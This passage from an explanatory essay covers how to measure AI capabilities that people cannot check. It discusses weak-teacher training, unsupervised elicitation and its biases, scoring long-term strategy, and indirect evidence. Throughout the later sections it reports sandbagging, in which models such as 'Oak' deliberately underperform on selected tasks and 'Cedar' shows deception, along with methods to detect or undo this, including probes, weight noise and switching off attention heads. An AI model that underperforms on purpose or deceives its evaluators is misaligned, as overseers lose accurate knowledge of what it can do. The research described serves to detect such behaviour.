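| OLMo2 7B | General knowledge | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | General knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Competition mathematics | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

The most striking result is in mathematics, where a teacher that got about one problem in 23 right was nearly as useful as a set of correct answers. Filtering added little there because random answers had already produced most of the gain, but it made a much bigger difference for OLMo2 7B. The network that does the filtering has to learn from questions with known answers. The network worked when those questions came from a different benchmark with the same format, but it became less reliable when the format changed,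 such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It may therefore be unreliable for a task like writing a ten-year strategy, which does not look much like either.

Other methods don't use a teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for a set of logically consistent answers that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on those answers. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way, without human labels, performed about as well as one trained with them.

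The weakness of such methods is that the answers they produce may consistently track something other than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods that use no labels, or labels only for an easy task. When a prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On a mixture of sums and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the sums.

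Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or teaching by a weaker model, so their results do not contradict those of Uzunoğlu and colleagues. They also note that they could see when a method failed because they had the correct answers to check against, which is true of all this work. On a task whose answers cannot be checked, the same failure would go unnoticed.

### Is it the definition that fails?

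Persuasion and long-term strategy are the usual examples of abilities that might exceed anything people could demonstrate or check, but even a superhumanly persuasive model could be tested on harmless topics. A researcher can ask people what they believe before and after they talk to the model, and reward it for changing their minds. However, testers can't ethically let a model try to talk a thousand people out of their savings, and they can't easily follow an effort at persuasion that lasts for years.

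Long-term strategies take too long to score. Suppose a strategy succeeds if it keeps a company ahead of its rivals for ten years. To measure a success rate of about 50 per cent with a standard error of five percentage points, testers would have to follow 100 companies for a decade, and by then the model would be obsolete.

The definition still works in this case, because *C* has a value even though nobody can measure it in time for the result to be useful. A short test can't even give a lower bound, because nobody knows by the end of the test whether the model's plans were any good.

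The definition itself fails only if there is no agreed way to score the task. For example, if people can't agree whether a country's best strategy is the one that makes it richest, safest or most free, the expected score *S* is undefined, and so is *C*. Choosing one of these goals would make *C* well defined, but models could rank differently under another.

*C* can be high even if no tester could bring the ability out on purpose, because it counts untried setups, including ordinary use. If a model would show brilliant strategy in ordinary use, *C* is high for any budget that covers such use. This answers a subtler objection, which is that the budget has to cover finding a setup as well as running it, and without a checker no tester could pick out the best prompt from a million others. Finding that prompt might then take an unlimited budget, which would make *C* low and a brilliant strategist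 incapable by definition. But writing a prompt can take little effort even if nobody knows it is the best one, so the budget doesn't have to cover identifying it as the best.

### Indirect evidence

Evaluators who cannot test an ability directly might begin with easier versions of the task. For example, they could train a model to run a simulated company for a week, which is quick to check, and then test it over a month and a year. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy examples closed 70 to 100 per cent of the performance gap between no training and training on hard examples. The benefit may shrink when the hard tasks are much harder. The method also depends on the model treating the easy and hard versions alike, and a model like Oak, which holds back only on selected tasks, might not do so.

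Testing component skills can sometimes give an upper bound on a model's capability at the whole task. Suppose running a company requires negotiation. If a model that has trained on good demonstrations of negotiation still succeeds in only 30 per cent of the negotiations it would face, it can't run the company successfully more than 30 per cent of the time. The bound is lower if the task needs several skills. For example, five independent skills at 90 per cent each give 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. These bounds assume that the skills are necessary. A model might avoid negotiation by making a product so cheaply that nobody can compete, and a tester who can't think of that strategy won't notice that the bound is wrong.

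Testers can forecast performance on the hardest tasks instead of measuring it. They plot how earlier models did on tasks that people can check, and extend the trend. Clymer adds that a model that suddenly falls below the trend may be sandbagging, although many abilities improve too irregularly for this to be a reliable sign. Errors in the earlier scores also carry over into the forecast. If testers under-elicited every earlier model by ten points, the forecast will be about ten points too low, and they won't be able to see the error in the smooth curve.

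A developer can allow for such errors by adding a safety margin, treating the model as somewhat more capable than its score indicates, but it is hard to choose how large the margin should be. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, a margin of ten points would have covered the two honest models' gains on science and reasoning, but not Oak's gain of 35. The researchers could measure these gains only because they could demonstrate the tasks. For a task that nobody can demonstrate, a developer could use the margin from a task that people can demonstrate, but the right margin is probably larger because the available elicitation methods are weaker.

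Finally, researchers can look inside the model. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, probes (simple detectors that read a model's internal activity) correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but they also raised false alarms about other models, and the team did not consider them reliable. Adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model hold back, raised scores by an average of 9 per cent on tasks where the models were underperforming and 4 per cent on tasks where they were not. The difference was too small and inconsistent to be very useful.

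Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They gave four models the same multiple-choice questions under two sets of instructions, one to answer correctly and one that gave the model a reason to answer wrongly. They compared the activity of the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. Heads that normally worked in groups were less closely connected when the model was underperforming. Switching off the heads whose connections had weakened most recovered some of the lost performance, more than switching off random heads did. Switching off these heads lowered the models' accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points.

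The method needs a baseline in which the model is known to be doing its best. Niyigaba and colleagues could create one by asking for correct answers to questions whose answers they knew. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can plan better than any human, they can ask it to do its best, but they have no way to tell whether it did.
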